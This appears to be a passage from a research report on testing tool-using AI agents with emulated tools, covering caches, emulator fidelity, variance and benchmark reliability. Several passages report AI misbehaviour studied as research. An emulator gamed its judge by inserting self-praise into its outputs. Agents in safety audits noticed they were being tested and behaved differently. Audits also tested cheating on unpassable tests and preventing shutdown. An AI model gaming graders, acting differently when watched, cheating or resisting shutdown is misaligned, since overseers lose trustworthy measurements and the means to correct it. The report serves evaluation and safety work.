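| GPT-4 (June 2023), backtracking | 11.7 | 35.0 | 97.0 |
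| GPT-3.5 (Nov 2023), no backtracking | 11.8 | 35.1 | 91.4 |
| GPT-3.5 (Nov 2023), backtracking | 11.4 | 34.5 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no backtracking | 11.6 | 35.0 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, backtracking | 11.8 | 34.5 | 77.8 |

With the final cache, about 3% of the older agents' calls had no stored reply, compared with 9% to 24% for the newer ones. The newer agents so got more fresh replies, from either a live API or the emulator, and their results were less repeatable. The difference grows over a long task. If each call has a 97% chance of being in the cache, independently of the others, an agent that makes ten calls has a 74% chance of finding all of them there. If each call has a 76% chance, the agent's chance of finding all ten falls to 6%.

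The middle column is more worrying, because it shows that without the last 13,828 of its 164,980 entries, the cache could answer only about 35% of each agent's calls. Those last entries must match the test tasks unusually well, but Guo and colleagues don't say which agents produced them. If they came from trial runs of the same agents, including the newer ones, a completely new agent might find a stored reply only about a third of the time. If they came from the older agents alone, 76% to 91% is a fair estimate for a new agent. Guo and colleagues were unsure whether the cache would still work well for future methods.

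This matters because researchers still use the test. In 2026, Kutschka and Geiger ran five configurations of open models on it, comparing JSON with two more compact formats. They used the cache, with a GPT-4 emulator for calls missing from it. Mistral Small passed 20% of the tasks with JSON, and 17% and 23% with the two compact formats. These differences are no larger than those Guo and colleagues got by changing the emulator's settings.

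The match also has to be exact, so a reworded or translated argument counts as a new call.

A cache covers more calls if the test has few tools. *GroupTravelBench* has over 250,000 stored records for ten travel tools, or about 25,000 per tool, while StableToolBench has about ten per API. No cache can cover free text, such as the body of an email, because it is rarely worded the same way twice.

### The human test

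Guo and colleagues also tested whether people could tell emulated replies from real ones. For each of 70 working APIs, they paired a real reply with an emulated reply to the same call. Three reviewers read a description of the API and chose the reply that looked more like a real one, or called it a tie. They also compared how relevant the replies were and how well they followed the documented format. Many pairs were ties, but when the reviewers did choose, they picked the emulated reply somewhat more often.

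In a separate check, one person judged whether 50 emulated replies followed the documentation. They rated 90% reasonable and 6% unreasonable, and were unsure about the rest.

These tests show that the emulator's replies look believable. The reviewers didn't check the facts, because Guo and colleagues, like Tang and colleagues, think an emulated reply only has to be reasonable. But the tests used 70 APIs that all still worked, so it was easy to collect real examples for the emulator to imitate. The server needs the emulator most for APIs that have stopped working, and the cache may have no examples for some of those.

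Realistic outputs aren't necessarily repeatable. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues sent five different calls to each of 60 emulated APIs, and only two APIs gave the same reply to more than one call. This shows that the emulator responds to the arguments instead of repeating a stock answer. Measuring repeatability would require sending the *same* call several times, which they don't report doing.

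### Giving the emulator a memory

Lyu and colleagues replaced exact matching with the emulator's own judgement. For each task, they keep a list of earlier calls and replies:

M = {(u₁, y₁), (u₂, y₂), …}

The software keeps a list of pairs (u, y), where u is a tool name with its arguments and y is the reply. The whole list goes into the emulator's prompt. If a new call means the same as one on the list, the emulator should return the stored reply. Otherwise it writes a new one, which the software adds to the list. The emulator checks for a match and produces the reply in a single model call.

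This works because each list covers only one task. In training, an agent might attempt a task 16 times with about ten calls each, so the list would have at most about 160 entries. After training, the lists averaged 30.1 entries, which easily fits into a prompt. A search for "M. Santos" could now return the same two payees as a search for "Maria Santos".

Outputs can still vary. The first reply to any new call is as random as before, so someone who starts again with an empty list will get a different bank. A language model also does the matching, and it may miss a match or treat "Maria Santos" and "Mario Santos" as the same person. The list doesn't record the state either, so if one attempt cancels an order, the stored reply confirming the cancellation could be returned in another attempt where the order is still active.

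Lyu and colleagues say that the list makes training much more stable, but they don't report how often the emulator repeats itself. An evaluator would want that figure for a test, and could easily get it by sending the emulator calls that are already on the list, some of them reworded.

### Open emulators with fixed weights

A downloaded model doesn't change unless someone changes it. In 2024, Guo and colleagues thought a trained open model would be the best long-term solution but considered the open models of the time too weak. A year later, some of the same researchers trained one with 7 billion parameters on real API replies (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*). Small emulators may be good enough for other purposes too. When Lyu and colleagues trained an agent with emulators of 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, the larger one didn't lead to better results.

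Fixed weights protect a test from silent updates. They also let evaluators share exactly the same emulator, whereas two laboratories with separate caches may end up with different outputs. But fixed weights don't guarantee fixed outputs. The model in the Feynman experiment was open and ran at temperature zero, and it still gave 80 different answers. To get repeatable outputs, an evaluator also has to run the emulator with the slower method, whose results don't depend on batch size, and keep the same software and type of graphics processor.

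With all of this in place, the same prompt gets the same reply every time, but the prompt can still vary. If it includes earlier steps, an agent that words a search differently will get different replies later. Without those steps in the prompt, the emulator's replies can't take into account that a payment has already gone through.

### Rules, an emulator and a cache together

*ParaAgent*, a system for training agents to make several tool calls at once, combines these ideas. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, describe a simulated environment with 50,011 tools and three layers:

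- Rules check that the tool exists and that the arguments fit its schema. As in Lee and colleagues' emulator, code alone handles faulty calls.
- A cache holds real replies that the researchers collected, as well as earlier replies from the emulator. If it contains the call, the agent gets the stored reply.
- An open model with 14 billion parameters writes the reply to any other valid call. Yue and colleagues trained it on 241,949 pairs of calls and replies. Its replies go into the cache.

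Unlike the StableToolBench server, this environment never calls a live API, so it doesn't depend on which services are working that day. The rules also make replies to calls with a missing argument fully repeatable, because these calls always fail, whereas the emulator might write a normal reply to them under StableToolBench's prompt.

The rule layer also adds some variation on purpose, producing occasional network failures and rate limits so that the agent learns to deal with them. Yue and colleagues used a 5% error rate when they generated example runs for training. At that rate, an agent that makes ten calls has a 40% chance of meeting at least one error. In a test, these errors would make the task harder for some agents than for others unless every agent met them at the same points.

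State is still the weak point, because the emulator's prompt contains only the tool's documentation and the current arguments. The researchers counted 43,087 strict dependencies among the tools, in which one tool needs a value or state change that another produces. Suppose one tool creates a document and another adds a table to it. If the agent skips the first step and makes up a document number, the rules can check the number's format, but nothing in the emulator's prompt shows that the document doesn't exist.

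Yue and colleagues used this environment only for training. They evaluated their agent using the APIs that came with each benchmark.

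## Do emulated tools behave like real ones?

Evaluators can test how closely an emulated tool matches the real one in three ways. They can ask people or a language model whether its outputs look real, compare its outputs and state changes with those of the real tool, or run the same agents on both and compare the scores.

An emulated tool can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Suppose an agent tries to pay Maria Santos £950 from an account that holds only £600. The real bank would refuse, but the emulated bank returns a confirmation that looks real and is wrong. This error doesn't affect the score if the evaluator only wants to know which Maria Santos the agent chose. But if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent tells the user about a refused payment, the test has failed, because the agent never saw a refusal.

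The human reviewers in StableToolBench judged appearance only. The other two tests need something real to compare with.

### Comparing outputs with real ones

Guo and colleagues made this comparison when they trained MirrorAPI, their open 7-billion-parameter emulator. They had a language model write requests to live APIs on an online marketplace and recorded the replies. They kept about 10,000 failed calls with missing or wrong arguments so that the emulator would learn to write error messages. GPT-4o then wrote further examples modelled on the recordings. The training set combined the recordings with GPT-4o's examples, for a total of 95,272 pairs of requests and replies from 7,437 APIs.

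For the test, they set aside 300 real calls to 49 other APIs. GPT-4o was also the judge, scoring each emulated reply from 1 to 10 for how well it fitted the documentation and the request. A second measure, BLEU, scores from 0 to 100 how much of the emulated reply's wording also appears in the real one.

| Emulator | Judge's score, successful calls | Judge's score, failed calls | BLEU, successful calls | BLEU, failed calls |
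|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.93 | 2.06 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| o1-preview | 7.67 | 1.81 | 19.2 | 8.4 |
| MirrorAPI | 6.86 | 8.28 | 35.6 | 89.9 |

The two general models did reasonably well on calls that had succeeded and very badly on calls that had failed. Better reasoning didn't solve the problem. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored highest on successful calls but did even worse than GPT-4o on failed ones. When GPT-4o reasoned about how the API works before replying, its score rose to 3.72 on failed calls but fell to 4.45 on successful ones.

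MirrorAPI's error messages match the real ones almost word for word, even for APIs that were not in its training data. This is probably because many APIs on the same marketplace use similar error messages, so the accuracy may not carry over to a bank's API with its own error codes. MirrorAPI's replies to successful calls match the real ones much less closely. An emulator also cannot learn today's exchange rate or the contents of a particular customer's account from training.

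MirrorAPI also did much worse on calls from StableToolBench's cache, with a judge's score of 4.76 and a BLEU score of 27.1. After Guo and colleagues trained it further on about 110,000 calls from that cache, its scores on held-out calls rose to 8.82 and 84.9. Evaluators who want this level of fidelity therefore need recordings of the tools they emulate, and collecting those recordings is part of the work that emulation is meant to avoid.

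### What a missing error message does

Suppose a bank's payment tool requires an eight-digit account number, and the agent leaves out a digit:

`pay(account_number="4471902", amount=950)`

The real bank would return an error such as "account_number must have 8 digits". A good agent would look up the number again and repeat the call, while a bad one might ignore the error and tell the user that the rent is paid.

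An emulator that rarely writes errors may instead return "Payment sent" and a reference number. Both agents then report the tool's output truthfully, and a judge model reading the trajectory has little reason to fail either. The test therefore doesn't show how differently the two agents would have behaved after an error.

Code can catch this fault if the schema specifies the number of digits. Other rules appear only in a tool's description. *Gecko* gives the example of a share-price tool that expects a ticker symbol such as AAPL. "Apple Inc." is valid text, so it passes the formal check, but the real tool would reject it. *Gecko* uses a language model to catch such errors of meaning. In a test on one set of benchmark tasks, its code caught every formal error, while GPT-4o caught 71% of the errors of meaning and a small open model caught 63%. Calls with the errors they missed would still get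 a normal reply. The checks rejected no correct calls.

### Comparing state changes

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict how a tool call changes an application's state. The test used 400 calls from 167 small, automatically generated applications, such as a sign-in system and a fund manager. Seven leading models were given the current state, the call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's text reply and list every change to the state. Liu and colleagues ran the code to get the right answer, and counted a prediction as correct only if the whole resulting state matched the one the code produced.

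The table shows the percentage of states each model got right, by the number of changes the call made.

| Model | No change | 1–2 changes | 3–6 changes | 7–12 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 22 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 40 | 12 | 16 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 44 | 14 | 28 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99 | 50 | 16 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100 | 46 | 17 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 40 | 17.5 | 26 |
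| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 48 | 17.5 | 18 |

A model that always answered "nothing changes" would score 100% on the first column, so the scores there are less impressive than they look. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the weakest model wherever the state does change, so its results alone would make the models as a group look worse than they are. Still, no model got more than half of the states right, even when only one or two things changed.

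The number of changes is only a rough guide to difficulty. Six of the seven models did better on calls with 7–12 changes than on calls with 3–6, because many of the largest updates repeat a single pattern. Blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar makes ten changes, but a model only has to write out the dates. Checking a one-time sign-in code makes five unrelated changes in three places, and all seven models got it wrong. Liu and colleagues later tested 1,300 calls, 100 for each number of changes from 0 to 12, and again found that accuracy did not fall steadily as the number of changes rose. The models got 53–81% of states right with one change, 1–6% with five and 6–24% with seven.

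Requiring everything to match makes the models look worse than they are. One of the five changes in the sign-in example records the time of the check. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields, but its time was off by 34 seconds, so its answer counted as wrong. No model could have inferred the exact time from the code, and an error that small would matter to few evaluators.

For the six models with published figures, times and automatically generated identifiers appear in 23–28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. GPT-5.4 got 48 of these 250 calls right, or 19%. If these unpredictable values were the only error in every failure that contains one, a fairer scoring rule would raise GPT-5.4's score to about 42%. The true figure is probably lower, since many of those answers had other mistakes too.

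Letting the models reason before answering didn't help much either. On calls that change the state, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 10% to 19%, but no other model moved by more than 2.5 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced most of the seven, and they may do better.

The models also made mistakes unrelated to clocks. One call was supposed to add three wildlife sightings to a database. Three models rejected them because of "invalid" latitudes such as 38.75, which is valid. A fourth called them duplicates entered within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. When another call marked a task as completed, DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already complete, although the state in its prompt listed it as in progress. The models seem to have followed their general idea of how such software works, even though they were given the actual code.

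This test is in some ways easier than ordinary emulation, where the emulator usually has neither the tool's code nor a reliable record of the state. Each call also started from the correct state, so mistakes couldn't build up over a run. But the test is also harder, because the emulator must match existing code, while one simulating an imaginary shop only has to be consistent. The results therefore matter most to evaluators who want a language model to stand in for a particular existing system.

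### Mistakes the agent cannot see

The models often gave the correct text reply even when they got the state wrong. For four of the models, the reply exactly matched the real one in 50–64% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. In the rent task, the agent would see a normal confirmation and might never check the balance, which hadn't changed.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) measured what agents do with a plausible but wrong tool output. Gurram changed one argument in the agent's first call just before it ran. For example, changing London to Manchester gave the agent a normal weather report for the wrong city. The tools were code, so this did not test emulation, but an emulator's mistakes could have a similar effect.

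In 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final results was 52.4% without the change and 74.5% with it. In the 376 pairs where the altered run's calls went through without errors, the shares were 26.3% and 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong output and repeat the call. The agents were mostly older models in a very simple test program, so current agents may recover more often.

When three judge models were given only the answer and a description of the task, their grades showed an overall increase of 2.5 points instead of 22. Such judges would miss most of the damage from an emulator's plausible mistakes.

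### Newer trained emulators

Requiring an emulated output to match the real one exactly penalizes harmless differences in times and identifiers, but checking only whether it looks real can miss factual errors. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) tried to avoid both problems in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. They collected 2,170 real outputs from runs of five strong agents on nine established benchmarks. File contents and calculation results had to match the real output exactly, while the version number of an already installed program only had to be plausible and a time only had to be valid. A judge model compared each predicted output with the real one and scored it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The final score, from 0 to 100, is the average of these five.

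The team also trained two emulators on more than 10 million recorded trajectories from real environments, including command lines, websites and phone apps. The larger one scored 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. On ordinary tool calls, which are the most relevant to the tests in this report, it scored 68.2, about the same as the model it was based on (68.3) and below GPT-5.4 (70.1). The smaller one, with 35 billion parameters, improved from 57.9 to 64.8 on these calls. Specialised training may therefore be most useful for evaluators who want a cheap emulator.

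Every model did worst on web search, where the best score was 37.8. Three judge models also each rated factual accuracy the lowest of the five qualities. This fits the MirrorAPI results: an emulator can learn the form of a reply more easily than the facts in it.

Without safeguards, an emulator trained on a judge model's scores could earn higher scores while its outputs became less like those of a real tool. During training, the Qwen Team's emulator began to insert self-praise into tool outputs, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because this raised its scores. The team added code-based checks and instructed the judge to give no credit for such phrases.

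The team then used the emulator to train other agents. Agents that practised on emulated web searches later scored 50.3% on search tasks, compared with 45.6% for agents that practised on a live search engine. The team had instructed the emulator to make the searches harder in useful ways, so the higher score doesn't show that the emulated searches were faithful to real ones. The method worked less well when the emulator had no detailed description of the starting state.

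### Do agents score the same?

If agents get the same scores with emulated tools as with real ones, small differences in the outputs may not matter to an evaluator. To test whether the scores match, Guo and colleagues generated new tasks for APIs that still worked and dropped any task in which a live tool failed, leaving 158. They then ran three models, each with two ways of working through a task, with live tools, tools emulated by GPT-4o and tools emulated by MirrorAPI.

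Every agent's pass rate with MirrorAPI was close to its pass rate with live tools, but pass rates were much lower when GPT-4o emulated the tools. Simply prompting a general model to emulate tools can therefore underestimate how well agents perform, at least with a model of GPT-4o's generation. This is surprising, because an emulator that rarely reports errors might be expected to make tasks easier.

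As in StableToolBench, each agent ran only once, so small differences between the pass rates mean little. An agent could also have the same pass rate with live and emulated tools but pass different tasks with each. The tasks included only working tools, so the comparison leaves out how agents cope with tool failures.

This omission can affect which agents look best. When Guo and colleagues ran StableToolBench with the version of MirrorAPI trained on its cache, GPT-4o passed 32.0% of tasks when it worked step by step and 30.9% when it could backtrack. They had expected backtracking to help more, and suggest that its benefit shrank because fewer tools failed, so the agent had less need to try another route.

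*Gecko* reports a more favourable result. The study took GPT-4o's solutions to tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls, and used the benchmark's own program to label each one a success or failure. A judge model then graded the same solutions twice, once with outputs from the benchmark's tools and once with emulated outputs. The "real" tools here are the benchmark's coded tools, not live services.

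With the coded tools, the judge recognised 96.7% of the successful solutions as successes. With emulated outputs, this fell to 91.3%. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both cases. Suppose an agent really succeeds on 61% of tasks, as GPT-4o did on this test. The pass rate the judge reports would be:

coded tools: 0.61 × 0.967 + 0.39 × 0.125 = 63.9%

emulated tools: 0.61 × 0.913 + 0.39 × 0.125 = 60.6%

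A difference of three points is small enough for many purposes. In this example, the emulated tools give a figure closer to the true 61%, but only because the judge's two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out. Because the experiment used finished solutions, it shows how emulated outputs affect the judge, but not how an agent would have responded to them at each step.

*Gecko* describes its emulator as less suitable for tools with hidden databases, such as airline reservation systems, because the emulator has no record of which flights exist. Its experiments on the successor to *τ-bench* therefore let the agent read from the benchmark's actual databases and emulated only the tools that change something. In the rent task, the agent would read a real payee list with two people named Maria Santos, and only the payment would be emulated. This avoids the emulator's greatest weakness, its lack of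 access to existing facts, while still preventing real transfers. However, the real balance would not reflect the emulated payment unless the evaluator also updated the database.

In another comparison by Gurram, four OpenAI models each attempted 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. The results were similar, but for two reasons they provide little evidence about whether emulated tools behave like real ones.

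The simulated tools in Gurram's smaller pilot were probably code. The paper doesn't explain how they worked, but the tools in its main experiments are Python functions, and its list of how the study used language models doesn't include writing tool outputs.

The pilot measured how often an agent gave a confident answer without any successful tool call, so it didn't compare pass rates either. This happened in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference well within the margin of 10 percentage points that Gurram had set in advance. But an agent that never calls a tool never sees an output, so the quality of the outputs can hardly affect the result. In 23 of the 33 pairs where the two runs differed, the agent called a tool in one run but not the other.

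### Does the agent notice?

Even accurate outputs can reveal to an agent that it is in a test. The agent may then behave better than it would in real use, in which case a safety test will underestimate the risk. Emulated outputs are one possible clue, for example if a file's contents change between two readings.

This concern applies to Petri, a tool for automated safety audits that Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers describe a scenario in ordinary language, and a language model called the auditor acts it out, writing the instructions, the user's messages and, as an emulator, the tool outputs. A judge model then grades the trajectory.

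Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates two kinds of clue that an agent is being tested. Some come from the scenario itself, such as an agent having unusual powers and access to secrets, and removing these could defeat the purpose of the test. Others come from flaws in the simulation, including unlikely user behaviour and inconsistent tool outputs, which researchers can try to eliminate. Anthropic added a second model that checks each of the auditor's steps before the agent sees it and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. It also added background detail to the scenarios so that the auditor had less to invent.

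They then counted how often agents said in their reasoning that they were being tested. For Claude models, the median reduction was 37.2% with the checking model alone, 21.7% with the rewritten scenarios alone and 47.3% with both. These are relative reductions, so using both would lower a rate of 20% to about 10.5%. This measure would miss an agent that suspected a test without saying so.

As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. When the researchers read the trajectories, they found that some agents had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among more ordinary material, so the decrease does not necessarily mean that the models behaved better.

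Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a stricter measure. They showed a judge model two trajectories, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. If the judge couldn't distinguish them, it would choose the audit half the time, but it did so only 4.6% of the time. When the auditor had access to real instructions, tool definitions and program code, the rate rose to 32.8%.

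The comparison covered 50 audits in which the agent had to fix a program but faced a test that it could not pass honestly. With access to real code, the auditor can copy actual files into its tool outputs instead of making them up. However, the judge read whole trajectories, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the tool outputs. The judge also had a real trajectory to compare with, which an agent in a test doesn't have, so the agent may find it harder to recognise an audit than these figures suggest.

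Making the audits more realistic didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. This result is somewhat reassuring for evaluators who use emulated tools, but it comes from one model and one kind of task. Even the improved audits were usually easy to tell from real use, so they can't show how the model behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test.

Sometimes the scenario is the main reason an audit looks unrealistic. Kissane and colleagues also tried an audit in which the agent could prevent its own shutdown. Even with real instructions and code, the judge almost never took it for real use. Rewriting the scenario alone raised that rate to 15.0%, and adding the real instructions and code to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a similar result for ordinary conversations.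 More realistic user messages didn't make whole audits harder to recognise, apparently because the scenarios were harmful and the conversations were structured unnaturally.

The latest version, Petri 3.0, lets users adjust the auditor and the agent separately. Its realism check is optional and, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, off by default, so two evaluators who report using Petri may have run audits of quite different quality. An add-on called Dish runs the agent inside real coding products such as Claude Code, with their actual instructions and tool definitions. According to the blog Useful Machines, the auditor still writes the tool outputs.

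## What does variation in tool outputs do to a comparison between agents?

If an emulated bank lists one Maria Santos in some runs of the rent test and two in others, an agent that happens to get the list with two more often may score lower without being any worse. The size of this effect depends on how much the tool outputs change an agent's chance of passing.

### The variance of a pass or fail score

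Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Let e be one version of the bank, meaning everything the emulator would reply in a particular run, and let p(e) be the agent's chance of passing with that version. The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, gives the variance of one run on one task:

Var(score) = E[p(e)(1 − p(e))] + Var(p(e))

E means the average over all the versions of the bank the emulator might produce. E[p(e)(1 − p(e))] is the variation that remains when the agent repeats the task with the same version. Var(p(e)) is the variation that emulation adds, and it comes from differences between versions. It is zero for deterministic tools that start from the same state, because they have only one version.

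Suppose half of the emulated banks contain one Maria, and the agent passes 90% of the time with those. The other half contain two, and it passes 30% of the time. Its average pass rate is 60%, and the variance is:

within a version: ½(0.9 × 0.1) + ½(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.15

between versions: ½(0.9 − 0.6)² + ½(0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09

total: 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.24

If a test has 156 tasks like this one, the standard error of the overall score is √(variance ÷ 156). That gives 3.1 percentage points for the variation within versions alone (variance 0.15) and 3.9 points for the total (variance 0.24). To reduce the total error to 3.1 points, the evaluator needs 0.24 ÷ 0.15 = 1.6 times as many runs.

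The total variance of a pass-or-fail score depends only on the average pass rate, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An agent that passes 60% of the time with deterministic tools has the same variance. So if an agent passes six out of ten emulated runs, the evaluator can't tell from the results whether the variation comes from the agent or the bank. To find out, the evaluator has to run the agent several times with the same version of the bank.

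### What happens when the outputs are fixed

The evaluator could save one emulated bank and use it in every run. The results would then vary less, but the agent's long-run pass rate on the task would be either 90% or 30% instead of the average, 60%. The evaluator couldn't tell from the results that another, equally plausible bank would give a very different rate. A hand-written bank has the same limitation, but its programmer can deliberately choose the number of Marias. If the test is about ambiguous requests, the bank should have two, and 30% is the figure the evaluator wants.

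Over many tasks, the effects of the fixed choices partly cancel out. If the evaluator saves one randomly chosen version for each of the 156 tasks, about half the tasks get the easy version. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when the evaluator uses the score to estimate the 60% average.

| Runs per task | New version for each run | Same saved version for every run |
|---|---|---|
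| 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.4 |

With saved versions, extra runs measure more precisely how the agent does with those versions. The remaining 2.4 points would shrink only with more tasks or more versions. If the emulator does something that affects every task, such as never listing two people with the same name, more tasks won't help either, and the score will settle near 90%.

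Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, fixed some facts and varied others. They had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers in Cairo over chat to build as many desk lamps as possible. They then used the record to build a test in which a language model emulates the workers, the shops and the city. In one early trial, the emulator wrote that the workers couldn't find the delivery address, and 14 finished lamps never arrived. In another, the workers found it easily.

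Ahmed and Khalil therefore gave the emulator a file of facts before each trial. Facts the real workers had seen are the same in every file. For facts they hadn't seen, such as the stock of other shops, the software draws values from a plausible range. A random seed determines these values, so an evaluator can keep the seed to repeat a trial with the same facts, or change it to see whether a result depends on the particular values drawn.

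### Comparing two agents

Fixing the outputs does less harm in a comparison, as long as the choice affects both agents alike. Take three agents with these pass rates:

| Agent | One Maria | Two Marias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Agent A leads B by 10 points with either bank, so it doesn't matter which bank the evaluator saves. Agent C checks with the user before every payment, which helps when there are two Marias but sometimes derails a simple task. A and C are equally good on average, but A leads by 30 points if the saved bank has one Maria, and C leads by 30 if it has two. The ranking of A and C therefore depends on which bank the evaluator saves, and repeated runs with that bank will keep giving the same ranking.

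Something similar may have happened in StableToolBench, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 swapped places when the emulator's settings changed.

Running both agents with the same versions of the bank also makes some comparisons more precise. The variance of the difference between their scores is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the two agents tend to pass and fail on the same versions. For A and B it is 0.09. The variance of the difference is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 per task if each agent gets its own random version, and 0.31 if they share one. Over 156 tasks, sharing versions lowers the standard error from 5.6 to 4.5 points. For A and C, the covariance is zero, so sharing versions does not reduce the variance. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes the same condition for simulations in general, where using the same random seeds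 on both sides of a comparison helps only if the results are positively correlated across seeds.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much this kind of interaction matters for scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps track of its progress. They analysed about 30,000 runs from 22 benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of a model and a scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves, because some models do better with one scaffold and some with another. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

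σ²(model) ÷ [σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold) ÷ n]

where σ²(model) is the variance between models, σ²(model × scaffold) is the variance due to models suiting different scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. The number of tasks doesn't appear in the formula. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.1, since most of the benchmarks they list have only two or three scaffolds.

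They didn't study emulators, but the algebra would be the same. If some agents do better with one emulator and some with another, adding tasks can't correct a ranking based on a single emulator.

### Same tools, different outputs

Two agents can see different outputs even when the tools are deterministic, because they may make different calls. One agent may search the payees for "Santos" and get five people. Another may search for "Maria Santos" and get two. A third may go straight to the payment history and find last month's rent payment without ever seeing the list of payees.

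In Yagubyan's study of consistency, even repeated runs of the same agent differed in this way, although all ten tools were deterministic. Agents completed 77.1% of the tasks correctly over the 1,140 runs. Those that used the same tools in nearly the same order each time were right in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for less consistent agents. Variation in the arguments had no clear relationship with success, and many of the differences were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capital letters.

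With an emulator, such trivial differences could start to matter because they change its prompt. Giving both agents the same random seed doesn't solve this.

Small differences also add up over a long task. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested five models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard with ten random seeds. Scores were stable on single-step tasks but varied by up to about 3% on longer conversations.

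Differences in tool outputs that result from the agents' own calls don't make a comparison unfair. Deciding what to look up is part of an agent's job, and an agent that finds last month's rent deserves credit for it. Deterministic tools have the advantage that all differences in the outputs come from the agents' calls, whereas an emulator may introduce others.

### Noise and bias

Averaging over many runs reduces noise, which varies from run to run, but not bias, which shifts the results in the same direction each time. When results are biased, more runs make the wrong answer look more certain.

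Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a large bias in a test built on *τ-bench*. To check an agent's work, the benchmark resets its database, carries out the correct solution and compares the result with the agent's. It doesn't restore the agent's version of the database afterwards. This is harmless when the benchmark scores a run once, but Chen's program scored each run again later, so the later scores were based on the correct solution instead of the agent's work.

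The success rate over 4,320 runs appeared to be 94.3%, but it was 65.5% after Chen corrected the error. With so many runs, the standard error of the original figure would be only about 0.4 points if the runs were independent, so the usual error bars would not have revealed the error. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent came first.

*MM-ToolSandBox* contains a less extreme example. Success rates barely moved when the same judge model graded the same trajectories three times, but this repetition couldn't show how much the scores depended on the choice of judge. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 48.8%, 53.5% or 58.5% on those trajectories, depending on the judge. The overall ranking stayed almost the same, but Kimi 2.6 and GPT-5.4 tied at 41.5% with the default judge, while Kimi led by about four points with each of the other two.

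Emulators can also have biases, such as rarely reporting errors. In *Memphis*, the simulated technicians who wired the lamps kept all 20 of their promises on time, whereas the real technicians had missed three of five. This happened because the facts file mistakenly gave only one technician a tendency to be late. A separate model checked each trial against that file and found nothing wrong, because the emulator was following the file correctly.

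Such a bias need not cancel out when two agents use the same emulator. Ahmed and Khalil derive a limit on how far an agent's average score in a simulation can be from its average score in the real world:

|real score − simulated score| ≤ R × Σₜ E[ε(hₜ, aₜ)]

R is the highest possible score. ε is the simulator's error at step t, or how much its probabilities for what happens next differ from the real ones, given the history hₜ and the agent's action aₜ. E averages over the situations this particular agent would reach in the real world. If an emulated bank's payment history is unreliable, it may distort the score of an agent that relies on it much more than the score of one that never opens it. The formula can't be used to calculate a figure for *Memphis* because Ahmed and Khalil didn't estimate the errors at each step.

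### Repeated runs and paired tasks

A single run can be badly misleading even when an effect is large. Ahmed and Khalil ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times on each of five seeds, both with and without a page of hints on where to buy parts and who could wire them. The model delivered eight lamps with the hints and eight without in the first round, then 30 with the hints and seven without in the second. Anyone who stopped after the first round would have concluded that the hints were useless. Tests that run each task once, including the nine-language test by government institutes, carry the same risk.

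Differences between runs on the same seed accounted for 88% of the variance in the number of lamps without the hints and 51% with them. There are too few runs to tell from these figures how much the facts in the file matter. With three runs on each of five seeds, about 71% of the variance would be expected to fall within seeds if the seed made no difference. The runs also repeat the agent, the emulator and the grader together, so it's impossible to tell which one caused the variation.

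An overall score can also vary less between runs than the results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one agent five times and found that its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of agents that use scientific simulation software, overall scores across a set of reruns had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, while 59% of questions changed between right and wrong. To judge whether an agent can be trusted with a particular task, an evaluator needs the results for that task.

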